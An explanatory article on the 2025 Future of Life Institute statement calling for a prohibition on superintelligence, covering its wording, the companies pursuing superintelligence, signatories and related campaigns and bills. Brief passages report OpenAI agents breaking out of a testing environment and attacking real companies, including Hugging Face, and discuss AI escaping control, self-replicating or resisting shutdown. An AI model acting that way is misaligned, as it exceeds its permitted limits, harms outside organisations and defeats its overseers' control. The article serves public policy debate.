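# Calls to prohibit superintelligence until there is scientific consensus on safety and public support

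## What do the calls to prohibit superintelligence ask for?

Superintelligence usually means an AI system, so far hypothetical, that would significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. Several leading AI companies have made it their goal, and since October 2025 a loose coalition of scientists, politicians, clergy and entertainers has campaigned to outlaw its development. The campaign's central text is the *Statement on Superintelligence*, released on 22 October 2025 by the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that has worked since 2014 on large-scale risks from new technologies. Apart from a short preamble, it is a single sentence in which the signatories call for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence". They want the ban "not lifted before" two conditions are met. There must be "broad scientific consensus" that developers will build superintelligence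 "safely and controllably", and the public must give the project its "strong" support, or "buy-in".

FLI's sentence does not specify who should act or where. It mentions no parliament, company, territory or United Nations body, and readers have to infer that only states can prohibit anything. Mary-Anne Williams, an AI researcher at UNSW Sydney who signed, described it as a call for a global ban in an essay that Asia Times reprinted. That is the natural reading, although the sentence does not include the word "global". In the preamble, FLI gave its purpose as creating "common knowledge" of how many experts and public figures oppose a rush to superintelligence. In game theory, a fact is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, gave creating common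 knowledge as his reason for signing, and thought that the statement required no particular policy in the short term.

The ban would apply to development, an earlier stage than much safety law covers. A drug company, for example, develops a compound and then has to satisfy a regulator before selling it. Nuclear power is a closer model. Max Tegmark, FLI's president, pointed out in Liron Shapira's debate *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball* that a company must show by calculation that a meltdown is less likely than once in 10,000 years before it may start building a reactor. A recent incident lends some support to regulating at this earlier stage. In the summer of 2026, according to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*, OpenAI's agents broke out of a testing environment and attacked real companies. Those agents were not superintelligent, but the damage came from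 a test rather than a product on sale.

It is harder to say where development begins. Williams wrote that the signatories want superintelligence research to stop, which could include theoretical work and small experiments. Mowshowitz read the sentence much more narrowly, as forbidding only acts with a substantial chance of being the proximate cause of a superintelligence. The entire work of some laboratories could be banned under the first reading and allowed under the second. Dean Ball, who helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan and was Tegmark's opponent in the debate, argued that nobody can find out whether superintelligence is safe without building at least large parts of it. He concluded that a ban would either cut off the evidence needed to end it or hand the work to one specially licensed group. This objection is serious under Williams's reading. Under Mowshowitz's,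 research on weaker systems could continue, and the open question is how far its results would hold for stronger ones.

### Superintelligence and the systems short of it

The preamble defines superintelligence when describing what the companies say they want to build. FLI's press release for the launch, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026; the year is that of the copy now on FLI's website), sets a lower bar, AI that outperforms all humans at "most" cognitive tasks. A system could beat every living person at mathematics, programming and law but remain clumsy at negotiation and at planning over years. It might well count as superintelligent under the press release's definition, but not under the preamble's. This difference would matter a great deal in a statute, though it hardly matters in an open letter.

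Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is less capable than superintelligence. It roughly matches people across most cognitive tasks, though definitions vary. Free Malaysia Today's *Celebrities, AI giants urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025) reports that the leading firms aim to build AGI and ultimately superintelligence. When FLI published the statement, frontier models, the most capable general systems of the day, were still less capable than AGI, and their abilities were uneven. Tegmark said in The World's *Nobel laureates sound the alarm over artificial superintelligence* (2025) that AI already surpassed people at speaking 200 languages and was extremely good at mathematics, but remained far below human level at certain other tasks.

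The 2025 statement does not call for a ban on AGI, but some of its sympathisers think that a workable ban on superintelligence would have to cover AGI too. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, describes what the prohibition could look like in practice. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit whose staff have long warned that superintelligence could cause human extinction. They worry that a ban on superintelligence alone would come too late because of automated AI research, in which AI systems do a substantial part of the work of designing and training other AI systems. An AGI able to do that could produce a superintelligence within months or a few years, so their draft treaty would halt AI's advance before anyone builds such an AGI.

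Their draft also limits training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. Regulators often fall back on this measure because nobody can reliably predict, before training a model, what it will be able to do. Compute is counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), such as single multiplications. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks and Safeguards* puts the largest training runs of 2025 at probably more than 10²⁶ FLOP, a one followed by 26 zeros. Scher and colleagues would prohibit runs above 10²⁴, a hundredth of that. They chose a low figure because nobody knows what scale of training produces dangerous abilities. Inspectors can in principle check compute, since frontier training needs thousands of expensive, specialised chips. But developers get more capability out of the same compute as algorithms and data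 improve, so a fixed limit allows more capable models over time. FLI used no compute threshold and described superintelligence purely by what the system could do.

The word "controllably" raises the problem of alignment, which is making an AI system pursue the goals that its developers or users intend. A modern model's behaviour emerges from an automated training process that adjusts hundreds of billions or even trillions of numerical weights, rather than from code that engineers write line by line. Scher and colleagues explain that nobody can set those weights by hand to give a model a chosen goal, or say with any certainty how it will act in situations that differ from its training. When today's models misbehave as a result, developers can often correct them afterwards. The signatories fear that developers would not get that chance with a superintelligent system.

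The statement does not oppose AI in general. FLI began the preamble by granting that AI tools may bring great gains in health and prosperity, and it treated superintelligence as a separate project that the companies are pursuing alongside them. Tegmark defines tools as AI that people can control, such as systems that cure cancer or eliminate traffic accidents. The statement has no exemption for tools and needs none, because the ban covers only superintelligence. A general agent of roughly human ability that its makers cannot reliably control would not be a tool in Tegmark's sense, but the signatories have not asked for it to be banned.

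The preamble lists concerns about economic obsolescence and disempowerment, losses of freedom, civil liberties, dignity and control, national security risks, and possibly human extinction. FLI attached no probabilities to these harms and presented them as concerns that others have raised. An evangelical pastor worried about human dignity and a computer scientist worried about extinction can therefore sign the same statement, so a signature alone is weak evidence that the signer expects a catastrophe.

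### The two lifting conditions

The logic of "not lifted before" is easy to misread. Let L stand for lifting the prohibition, C for broad scientific consensus and B for strong public buy-in. The signatories assert

L → (C ∧ B)

or in words: if anyone lifts the ban, both conditions must already hold. Unanimous scientists and a hostile public would not be enough, and neither would an eager public and divided scientists. The signatories do not assert the converse, (C ∧ B) → L. A legislature could find that both conditions hold and keep the ban anyway, out of religious conviction, say, or fear of mass unemployment, without contradicting a word of the statement. Each condition is necessary, and nobody has promised that the pair is sufficient.

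The consensus condition requires scientists to agree that superintelligence *will* be developed safely and controllably. They would have to predict what the actual developers will do, given their budgets and rivals, so proof that a careful laboratory *could* do it safely and controllably would not be enough. Confidence that the system will be benevolent would also fall short if nobody could correct it or switch it off, because the condition requires both safety and control.

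FLI and its allies changed this wording when they repeated the demand in 2026. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) lists 33 principles on AI. The one headed "No Superintelligence Race" calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence "until" there is broad scientific consensus that it "can" be done safely and controllably, along with strong public buy-in. "Can" requires only that a safe way exists. "Until" suggests, in ordinary English, that the ban ends once the conditions hold, although it does not strictly mean that. Both changes make the demand milder, whether or not the drafters intended that, but it would be rash to read much into them, because signatories agree with "the spirit" of the principles, according to the document version of the same text, the Future of Life Institute's *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026). A neighbouring principle is stricter than anything in the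 2025 statement. It rules out AI designed to improve itself autonomously, to replicate itself or to resist shutdown, and sets no condition for lifting the ban.

FLI also did not specify who would decide when scientists agree, what counts as "broad" or "strong", who would enforce the prohibition, what the penalty would be, or any date. Tegmark has since sketched a way to fill these gaps. In the debate with Ball he proposed an "FDA for AI", modelled on the American agency that approves medicines. Companies would have to show that a powerful system stays under control and does not, for example, teach terrorists to make biological weapons. Independent scientists with no financial stake would weigh harms against benefits, and the law would not need to define superintelligence. Ball answered that this is a licensing regime for frontier AI and no longer a ban on superintelligence. He had a point,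 because Tegmark's agency would approve any system that passed, whereas FLI's statement does not commit to lifting the prohibition once its conditions are met. The agency would also leave the decision to experts, with no separate role for public buy-in.

Tegmark made a weaker argument when he claimed that anyone who rejects the statement must think companies should be allowed to build superintelligence with no consensus that it can be controlled and no sign that people want it. Ball rejected a legal ban because he expects any statutory definition to cover beneficial systems, such as one that solves the outstanding problems of mathematics, and because he fears the concentrated power of whoever would run the permitted research. A person can hold both of Ball's views and still hope that nobody builds superintelligence recklessly.

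Even supporters disagree about what kind of rule they have endorsed. A prohibition lasts until somebody changes the rule, whereas a moratorium is meant to end after a set time or once a condition is met. Williams called the statement a ban and said expressly that it was not a temporary pause, while the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* called it a moratorium. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who signed, said in Hardin's press release that it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a requirement for adequate safety measures. FLI's own term, prohibition, is the most accurate of these because, although the conditions make the rule resemble a moratorium, nothing in the text would end it automatically.

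### Why supporters want the rule first

Supporters want the rule in place before the system exists because they doubt that anyone could impose it afterwards. Tegmark argues in The World that intelligence gives power. People keep tigers in cages because people are smarter, not because they are stronger, and an AI smarter than people would have the same advantage over them. He said that pulling the plug would be no more practical than unplugging a heat-seeking missile in flight. Scher and colleagues add that the hardest alignment problems will probably appear only at levels of ability where humanity could not recover from a failure, so people could not learn from accidents as they usually do. A guest commentary for RUSI, a British defence think tank, argued on state security grounds that no government has an interest in anyone developing a technology that nobody can control. Time may also be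 short. Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, warned in 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* that AI development might be approaching a point where it involves little or no human input. These arguments depend on the premise that a superintelligence would escape control by default. Ball thinks that is improbable, and he suspects that no leading company would release a model that looked capable of overthrowing the government. But supporters fear that the danger begins during development, so a company's restraint about release would not address their concern.

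### From open letters to bills

The demand grew out of two open letters from 2023. In March, FLI called for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. In May, the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement listing the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war, but proposed no measures. Mowshowitz observed that the statement of 22 October 2025 falls between the two, since it is more prescriptive than the May 2023 statement but would not stop work on ordinary AI.

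The coalition behind the Pro-Human AI Declaration met in New Orleans from 26 to 28 January 2026, and FLI announced the text on 4 March. In September, legislators in the UK and the US proposed bans. The Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill in the House of Commons on 8 September. The campaign group ControlAI drafted the bill, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*. Figueiredo (2026) reported the same day, in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*, that the government would not support it. Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September and Representative Greg Casar introduced the House version a day later, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. Sanders and Casar's official summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence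 Act*, lists a ban on superintelligence and a separate pause on other advanced AI until a new federal regulator is running and has set its rules.

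## Which companies say they are building superintelligence?

The 2025 statement assumes that leading AI companies want to build superintelligence. Andrea Miotti, who runs ControlAI, wrote in the online magazine Persuasion in June 2026 that these companies are "explicitly trying" to build it, and that such systems would be fully autonomous and able to overpower a country's security institutions. Meta, OpenAI, Microsoft, Alibaba and the start-up Safe Superintelligence Inc. (SSI) did all publicly declare the goal of building superintelligence in 2025. However, none of them says it wants a machine that nobody can control, and their descriptions of superintelligence range from a personal assistant to a system that redesigns itself.

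### What the companies mean by the word

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called his company "before anything else" a "superintelligence research company" in his June 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity*. He had written that January that OpenAI knew how to build AGI and was beginning to aim beyond it. Altman does not define superintelligence in the essay, but he writes that humanity is close to building it and does not yet know how far past human-level intelligence it can go. His comparisons between machines and people are loose. He suggests, for example, that ChatGPT is in some sense already more powerful than any human who has ever lived, but he is referring to its influence on the hundreds of millions of people who rely on it, not its ability.

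Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, has given a more exact definition. Outlook India's *Beyond Human Intelligence* quotes it as "AI that surpasses human intelligence in every way", which is at least as demanding as FLI's. Yet his letter of 30 July 2025, Meta's *Personal Superintelligence*, mostly describes a consumer product. Everyone would have an assistant that knows them deeply, helps them reach their goals and be a better friend, and sees and hears what they do through a pair of glasses. Zuckerberg contrasted this with unnamed rivals who, he said, want superintelligence "directed centrally" to automate all valuable work. He disagrees with those rivals about who should control superintelligence. An assistant that surpassed people in every way would be equally capable whether it was spread across a billion pairs of glasses or kept in one data centre, and FLI's prohibition would cover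 it in either case.

Microsoft says it is building "humanist superintelligence", a narrower kind of system that would tend to be specific to one domain and have limited autonomy. Mustafa Suleyman, who heads its AI division, described the plan in *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* on 6 November 2025, two weeks after FLI published the statement. He distinguishes it from superintelligence as usually defined. His main example is medicine. By his figures, a Microsoft system solved 85% of the diagnostic case challenges in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, while human doctors reach about 20% at most.

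FLI's ban would not cover a system that only diagnosed disease. The same post also describes an AI companion that would teach, organise and advise anyone who wanted one. It is less clear whether the ban would cover that product, because it does not seem confined to one domain.

Eddie Wu, Alibaba's chief executive, set no such limits when he spoke at the company's annual conference in Hangzhou on 24 September 2025. The writer Afra Wang published an English transcript in *AI Prophecy from Hangzhou* (2025) and thought this was the first time a major Chinese technology company had seriously promoted artificial superintelligence. Wu described three stages, in which AI first learns from humanity's written record, then assists people by using tools and writing software, and finally surpasses them. He said the third stage would take two breakthroughs. The system would need raw data from the physical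 world instead of people's summaries of it, and it would have to learn by itself, building the infrastructure for its own retraining and upgrading its own architecture. Of the five companies' descriptions, Wu's is the closest to what the signatories fear.

SSI has published the least. Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, co-founded it in 2024 with "one goal and one product: a safe superintelligence". SSI and NVIDIA's *Ilya Sutskever’s Safe Superintelligence Inc. and NVIDIA Announce Long-Term Strategic Partnership* (2026) repeats that phrase and also refers to "a powerful and robustly aligned artificial intelligence", but does not specify how powerful it would be or how anyone would recognise the finished product.

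Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI have generally used terms other than "superintelligence". In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote of "powerful AI", by which he meant a system smarter than a Nobel laureate in most relevant fields. He thought it could arrive as early as 2026. Google DeepMind usually describes its aim as AGI, and xAI's stated mission is to understand the universe. A system that outdid Nobel laureates in most fields would be well past AGI and not far short of superintelligence as the statement describes it, even if its maker used another term.

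### Dates and self-imposed limits

None of the five declarations gives a year for superintelligence. Altman's essay gives the most dates, but for other developments. He expected systems that produce novel insights in 2026, perhaps robots that do real-world tasks in 2027, and abundant intelligence and energy in the 2030s. Zuckerberg wrote that superintelligence was "now in sight" and that the rest of the decade would probably be decisive. Suleyman promised medical superintelligence, a narrower product, "in the next few years". Wu called AGI inevitable but put no dates on his three stages. Forecasts this vague are hard to disprove, and a legislator could not plan around them.

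The companies' stated limits vary more than their dates. Altman proposed first solving alignment to the point where developers can "robustly guarantee" that AI systems pursue what people collectively want over the long term, and only then making superintelligence cheap and widely available. This order resembles FLI's first condition for lifting the prohibition. But Altman said only that this "might be" the best path, and he did not say who would decide that the problem was solved or what OpenAI would do if it was not.

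Zuckerberg promised rigour about risks and care over which models Meta open-sources, or releases for anyone to run and modify. Nolan (2025), in *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be ‘careful about what we choose to*, saw a sign that the company might be preparing to scale back its open releases. That would be a real change of policy for Meta, but it would restrict only what the company releases, not what its researchers build. SSI promised on its website, as quoted by Fortune (2025), to advance capabilities "as fast as possible" while keeping safety ahead. Outsiders cannot check whether it has done so, since the company guards its research closely and described the look it gave Nvidia as rare. Wu's speech contains no limits and no discussion of safety.

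Suleyman, who heads Microsoft's superintelligence team, went furthest in acknowledging the risks. *Microsoft superintelligence team promises to keep humans in charge* (Albergotti, 2025) quotes him as saying that accelerating at all costs would be "a crazy suicide mission", and reports that Microsoft would put human control ahead of maximum capability. In his own post, Suleyman wrote that every laboratory and government would have to contain and align a system designed to keep getting smarter "in perpetuity", and that nobody he had met had a reassuring account of how to do it. He also acknowledged that less safe designs might develop faster than his. He in effect agreed that the statement's consensus condition was not met, but whereas the signatories called for a prohibition, he chose to build a restricted kind of superintelligence and ask companies and governments to coordinate.

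### AI systems that do AI research

Most of the companies expect AI to do a growing share of the work itself. Zuckerberg opened his letter by reporting "glimpses" of Meta's systems improving themselves, slowly but undeniably. Altman called the use of AI tools to build better AI a "larval version" of recursive self-improvement, in which each system helps create a more capable successor. He added that this is not the same as a system rewriting its own code without people. The attraction for him is speed, because a laboratory could do ten years of research in one year, or even in a month. Kahn (2025), in *Past the event horizon?*, reported that social media users hotly debated Altman's claim that the takeoff had begun, but Kahn thought that new research supported Altman.

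Wu made self-improvement part of his definition of superintelligence. Suleyman regarded it as the main reason for worry and wanted real restrictions on autonomy. A company that plans to automate its own research is working on the step that Scher and colleagues most want to stop, whether or not it uses the word superintelligence. Anthropic, for example, says it delegates a growing share of its development work to AI agents, according to Outlook India, which adds that no AI system has yet developed a successor fully autonomously.

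By late 2026 the companies' leaders sounded more confident, and some of them also sounded more worried. In July, days after OpenAI discovered that its agents were probably behind the attack on the AI company Hugging Face, Fortune (2026) quoted Altman as saying that superintelligence would be "hugely positive" and that he was excited to get to work on it. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* reported that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said in September that the company's new model, Astra, could be powerful enough to count as AGI. Altman had previously said that OpenAI was aiming beyond AGI.

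Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta Superintelligence Labs, wrote in late 2026 that "superintelligence is arriving" and that the next year would have great consequences. According to RBC-Ukraine's *ИИ приближается к сверхчеловеческому уровню*, he argues that AI research is intellectually easier than proving the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, so models that can do such mathematics may already be able to automate part of their own development. He thinks the main obstacles are missing specialist knowledge, poorly arranged workflows and the need to run real experiments.

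The argument is weaker than it looks. According to RBC-Ukraine, Wang treats the hypothesis as proved. Outlook India reports that it remains unsolved, although an unreleased Anthropic model had made an impressive improvement to a related bound, from 41.6% to 67.2%. Even a full proof would not show that a model can choose worthwhile experiments, run them on scarce hardware and interpret messy results, and Wang's own list of obstacles includes much of that work.

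Wang also said it was lazy thinking for the industry to treat superintelligence as inevitable and discuss only how to make it safe. He argued that society should not passively hand over control of its future, and that companies should build technology that extends people's freedom. A signatory of FLI's statement could have made the same argument, although Wang was running a laboratory named after superintelligence.

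### Are the declarations marketing?

There are good reasons to discount what the companies say. Suleyman's post ends with an invitation to apply for jobs. Wu was addressing customers of a cloud business, and TechNode (2025) reports that he expected only five or six global cloud platforms to dominate. Forrester's analysts thought superintelligence might be a distant goal for Alibaba but found its approach to cloud computing practical. Afra Wang enjoyed the speech, but she had spent the preceding weeks touring Chinese technology parks, where she found an ordinary air conditioner sold as an AI product and a half-empty "AI Town" that a professor working there dismissed as real estate. *Sam Altman's 'gentle singularity' message to an anxious public* treats Altman's essay as serious but also as persuasion, with a title that makes an enormous change sound manageable. Goldman (2025), in *Mark Zuckerberg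 is pouring billions of dollars into AI ‘superintelligence’*, asked why Meta's pitch felt so underwhelming. Axios reports that some critics consider even the warnings of doom a form of hype, because such warnings advertise how powerful the products are.

The companies have also spent heavily, although spending is ambiguous evidence that they are building superintelligence. Alibaba committed 380 billion yuan, about $52 billion, to AI infrastructure over three years, and planned for its data centres to use ten times as much energy in 2032 as in 2022. But it could rent out those data centres at a profit even if superintelligence never arrived.

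Karén Simonyan, the chief scientist of Microsoft's AI division, and other core researchers shifted their focus to the company's new superintelligence team, according to Axios' *Microsoft launches "Humanist Superintelligence" push* (2025). The timing is at least partly explained by Microsoft's earlier agreement with OpenAI, which had limited what Suleyman could do. He announced the team after the two companies renegotiated it, Goldman and Kahn (2025) report in *Microsoft, freed from relying on OpenAI, joins the race for ‘superintelligence’*.

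SSI is the best test because it has no other business to explain the money. Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* reported in August 2026 that the company had raised $7 billion and hired just over 50 people, or well over $100 million per employee. Singh's *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?* puts the total at $8 billion. Nvidia supplied about $5 billion of it after seeing the research. The partnership is meant to increase SSI's computing power tenfold. This is a large bet by a well-informed investor, but it is safer than it appears because Globes expects Nvidia to get its money back through SSI's purchases of its chips. Investors were also pressing Sutskever to show progress towards a product. Singh, citing The Economist, reports that 29 new AI laboratories raised $23 billion in two years although fewer than 35% had released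 anything commercial, so investors have been willing to fund ambition alone.

The money is therefore reasonable evidence that the companies intend to build very capable general systems, but poor evidence that they are about to succeed. FLI's statement depends only on the intention. Recruiting may even make the companies' declarations more accurate over time, because a company that attracts researchers by promising superintelligence ends up employing people who came to build it. The premise needs narrowing for Microsoft, whose declared aim, taken at its word, is a set of restricted systems that FLI's proposed prohibition would not cover.

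## Who organised and signed the 2025 statement?

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) wrote the 2025 statement and circulated it for signature, as Nolan (2025) reported on the day of the launch in *Prince Harry, Richard Branson, Steve Bannon, and ‘AI godfathers’ call on AI*. FLI's five founders include Max Tegmark, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and Anthony Aguirre, who now runs it. It is wealthy for a campaigning nonprofit, with an endowment of about $666 million in 2021, and has more than 35 full-time staff in the US and Europe. In early 2026 it spent $8 million on advertisements aimed at voters in five American states, according to TAG24's *Left, right, and faithful unite in coalition demanding human control over AI*. FLI also donates to the publisher of Transformer, which disclosed this in its report on the statement, *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI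 advisor call for superintelligence ban*.

No major AI company had heeded FLI's 2023 call for a six-month pause. The organisers told TIME that they tried again, with a narrower demand, because they believed superintelligence could arrive in as little as one to two years, which was at the short end of forecasts at the time. Tegmark said in an interview for *Prince Harry, Meghan Markle join with Steve Bannon and Steve Wozniak* (O'Brien, 2025) that he wanted to stigmatise the race to superintelligence until the US government stepped in. A broadcaster popular with Donald Trump's voters may help that effort more than another professor would, and O'Brien saw the recruitment of Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck as an appeal to Trump's movement.

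### The names on the list

The signatories include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, for work that underlies today's AI. Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, also signed, as did Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University in Beijing, a Turing Award winner and the best-known Chinese scientist among the names that the Future of Life Institute (FLI) publicised. FLI's October 2025 newsletter, *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence*, also mentions researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, and AI company executives such as Emad Mostaque and Peng Zhang.

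FLI counted five Nobel laureates at launch and eight by the end of the month. The original five were Hinton, the physicists Frank Wilczek and John C. Mather, the economist Daron Acemoğlu, and Beatrice Fihn, who led the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons when it won the Peace Prize. Only Hinton is a computer scientist. The others add authority to the list but have no special knowledge of whether anyone could control a superintelligent system.

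The security officials who signed include Admiral Mike Mullen, who chaired the Joint Chiefs of Staff under George W. Bush and Barack Obama, and Susan Rice, Obama's national security adviser. Signatories from the American right include Bannon, once Trump's strategist, and Beck, a conservative commentator. Johnnie Moore, an evangelical leader who signed, was one of Trump's earliest supporters and advisers, according to Transformer. Walter Kim, another evangelical, and Paolo Benanti, who advises the Pope on AI, also signed. The business figures include Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and Richard Branson of Virgin, neither of whom runs a company that builds frontier models.

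Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, signed, along with several British and European parliamentarians and seven former members of the US Congress. Mowshowitz also lists Don Beyer, a sitting Democratic congressman from Virginia, among the signers. Most of the prominent American officials on the list had already left office, so they could not vote for a ban. The artists include Stephen Fry, Kate Bush, Grimes, Joseph Gordon-Levitt and will.i.am, who has embraced AI in his music. Prince Harry and his wife Meghan, the Duke and Duchess of Sussex, also signed and featured in most of the headlines.

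### Who stayed off it

FLI publicised no signature from the head of any leading American AI company. Tegmark told O'Brien that he had written to the chief executives of all the major ones without expecting them to sign. He said he sympathised with them because they were stuck in a "race to the bottom" and felt irresistible pressure not to let a competitor overtake them. This is only Tegmark's account, but it fits their record. Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis, who lead OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, had all signed the Center for AI Safety's 2023 sentence on extinction risk, which did not commit them to any specific action. Elon Musk signed FLI's pause letter that year while quietly founding his own AI company.

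Dean Ball refused to sign. In an exchange that Mowshowitz reproduces, Ball wrote that he would have stayed silent if the statement had simply said that nobody should ever build superintelligence. He objected to the safety condition, which he thought would stall existing research. This surprised Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who signed and who had assumed that the drafters included the condition as a concession to people like Ball. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, endorsed Ball's criticism and called the statement a "Stop AI" letter. Krishnan had also said that he did not expect even AGI any time soon. Mowshowitz replied that if Krishnan was right, a reasonable version of the ban would hardly affect AI development for years.

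Employees of the companies have been more willing than their chief executives to sign statements. In July 2026, more than 1,200 people at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta, including senior executives, asked the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They did not ask for a prohibition. FLI's newsletter mentions signatories of the 2025 statement at the same four companies but gives no number, so it is hard to say which demand has more support within them.

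### From 700 signatures to 71,390

The news agency AFP reported more than 700 signatories on 22 October 2025. Nolan reported more than 1,000 before 9 a.m. in New York that day, and FLI claimed over 15,000 later the same day. Mowshowitz recorded 32,214 shortly afterwards. The count had passed 50,000 by the time the Center for AI Safety wrote about it, and FLI reported almost 65,000 in its October newsletter. On 26 July 2026 the statement's website showed 71,390, including 5,000 from a copy of the petition run by the online campaign group Ekō.

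The Future of Life Institute (FLI) has published conflicting signature counts. In June 2026, its list of open letters appeared to credit the statement with 134,015 signatures, nearly twice the number on the statement's own website a month later. The list also misdates the statement to September 2025, which is some reason to distrust it, but nothing on either site explains the gap. In early December 2026, FLI's home page featured newer projects and gave no updated total. If the lower figure is right, about nine in ten signatories had signed by the end of October 2025, and the total mostly reflects the attention the launch attracted.

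All published signatures go through email verification, filters for spam and duplicates, and a review by FLI's staff. FLI has either been in direct contact with the signatories it marks as verified or found a public declaration from them online. The 5,000 signatures from Ekō may have had less scrutiny. A forum user called plex, who shared the statement on launch day, guessed that Ekō checked signatures less strictly.

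Even an accurate count of signatures would be weak evidence of public opinion, because people who disagreed could not sign against the statement and nobody knows how many read it without signing. FLI's newsletter has more than 60,000 subscribers, so a total of this size could come largely from people who already followed the organisation. A poll of randomly chosen adults is a better guide, and FLI released one alongside the statement. The total also does not show what share of AI researchers want a prohibition, since it mixes them with everyone else. The individual names are better evidence, because a verified signature shows that a specific person accepted the statement's wording. They also serve FLI's aim of creating common knowledge, since Rice and Bannon can each see that the other signed.

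### What they thought they were signing

Some signatories want superintelligence built safely, while others do not want it built at all. Russell, Bengio and Kim all left open the possibility of building it one day. Russell saw the statement as only a safety requirement, and pointed out that the technology's developers themselves say it has a significant chance of causing human extinction. Bengio said in Hardin's press release that scientists must work out how to design systems that are "fundamentally incapable of harming people", and that the public needs a much stronger say. Kim objected to a race without "clear and morally informed parameters".

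Moore left less room for lifting the ban. He called the creation of superintelligent machines immoral and "completely unnecessary" as well as dangerous, and the historian Yuval Noah Harari also thought it unnecessary. Someone who considers the project immoral has no obvious reason to support lifting the ban just because engineers have learned to control the machines. Moore and Bengio could sign the same sentence because it doesn't commit anyone to lifting the prohibition. They might well disagree about lifting it if the conditions were ever met.

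Fry argued that superintelligence would "by definition" be a power that people could neither understand nor control. This goes further than the statement, because FLI defined superintelligence by how well it performs, which leaves open whether people could control it. If Fry were right, scientists could never agree that superintelligence would be controllable, and the ban would be permanent.

A few signatories seem to have had other technologies in mind. Gordon-Levitt complained about AI that imitates humans, grooms children and makes "zillions of dollars serving ads", and said that this is what the big companies mean by superintelligence. His description fits the personal assistant Meta has advertised better than it fits the preamble's definition. Products of that kind are already on sale, and the prohibition would not cover them. Jon Wolfsthal, a former National Security Council official,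 wrote about AGI, which the statement does not cover either. He wanted nobody to unleash it until its developers and funders know it cannot escape human control.

Kokotajlo thought the statement was "basically common sense", though not a detailed policy. He remembered hearing at OpenAI that the company needed to sell the public on AGI, or people would be angry and not let it build the technology. Tristan Harris, a technology critic, addressed the objection that the US and China would never cooperate. He said President Xi had personally asked that his last meeting with President Biden include an agreement to keep AI out of both countries' nuclear command systems. That is a much smaller concession than giving up superintelligence, but it shows that the two governments can agree on a limit when both see the danger.

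### The parallel campaigns of 2025

On 16 September, five weeks before FLI launched the statement, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book arguing that superhuman AI would kill everyone. In a piece of the same title marking the book's first anniversary, Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien (2026) recalled that Bannon and Bengio had both praised it and that Representative Brad Sherman had held it up in Congress in January 2026.

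Yudkowsky has long thought that open letters ask for too little. He declined to sign FLI's pause letter in 2023 and explained in TIME that it understated the problem, though he thought a six-month moratorium was better than none. He was worried about the period after AI becomes smarter than people. He argued that nobody can calculate in advance where the critical thresholds lie, so a laboratory could cross one without noticing. On that view, waiting until a system is recognisably close to superintelligence is dangerous, and the treaty that colleagues at his institute drafted would stop development well before then. Soares would also have written FLI's 2025 statement differently, but he supported it because he did not want to quarrel over small differences.

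The Global Call for AI Red Lines followed on 22 September, when the journalist and Nobel Peace laureate Maria Ressa announced it at the United Nations General Assembly. About 200 politicians and scientists signed at first, including ten Nobel laureates. They asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on red lines, meaning limits that no AI system or user may cross, according to AFP. FLI's statement sets no such deadline. But the call leaves the choice of red lines to governments. It only suggests examples, such as using AI to design biological weapons, carry out mass surveillance or impersonate people, and a treaty could forbid all of those while still permitting superintelligence.

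PauseAI, a protest movement founded in 2023, wants governments to halt the training of the most powerful general systems. Its demand would apply to AI companies' current work, whereas FLI's depends on how close a system is to superintelligence. The two groups still cooperate, and in March 2026 both endorsed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*, as did Ekō and ControlAI.

ControlAI announced on 11 December 2025 that more than 100 UK legislators had backed its campaign, after about a year's work (Friedman, 2025, *More Than 100 UK Lawmakers Back Call for Regulations on Advanced AI*). They came from several parties and sat in the Commons, the Lords and the devolved legislatures of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. They included Viscount Camrose, a former minister for AI, and Lord Browne of Ladyton, a former defence secretary. In the campaign text, ControlAI warned that superintelligent systems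 would compromise national and global security, but asked only for "binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems". This was less than ControlAI itself wanted, and a legislator could support it and still vote against a ban.

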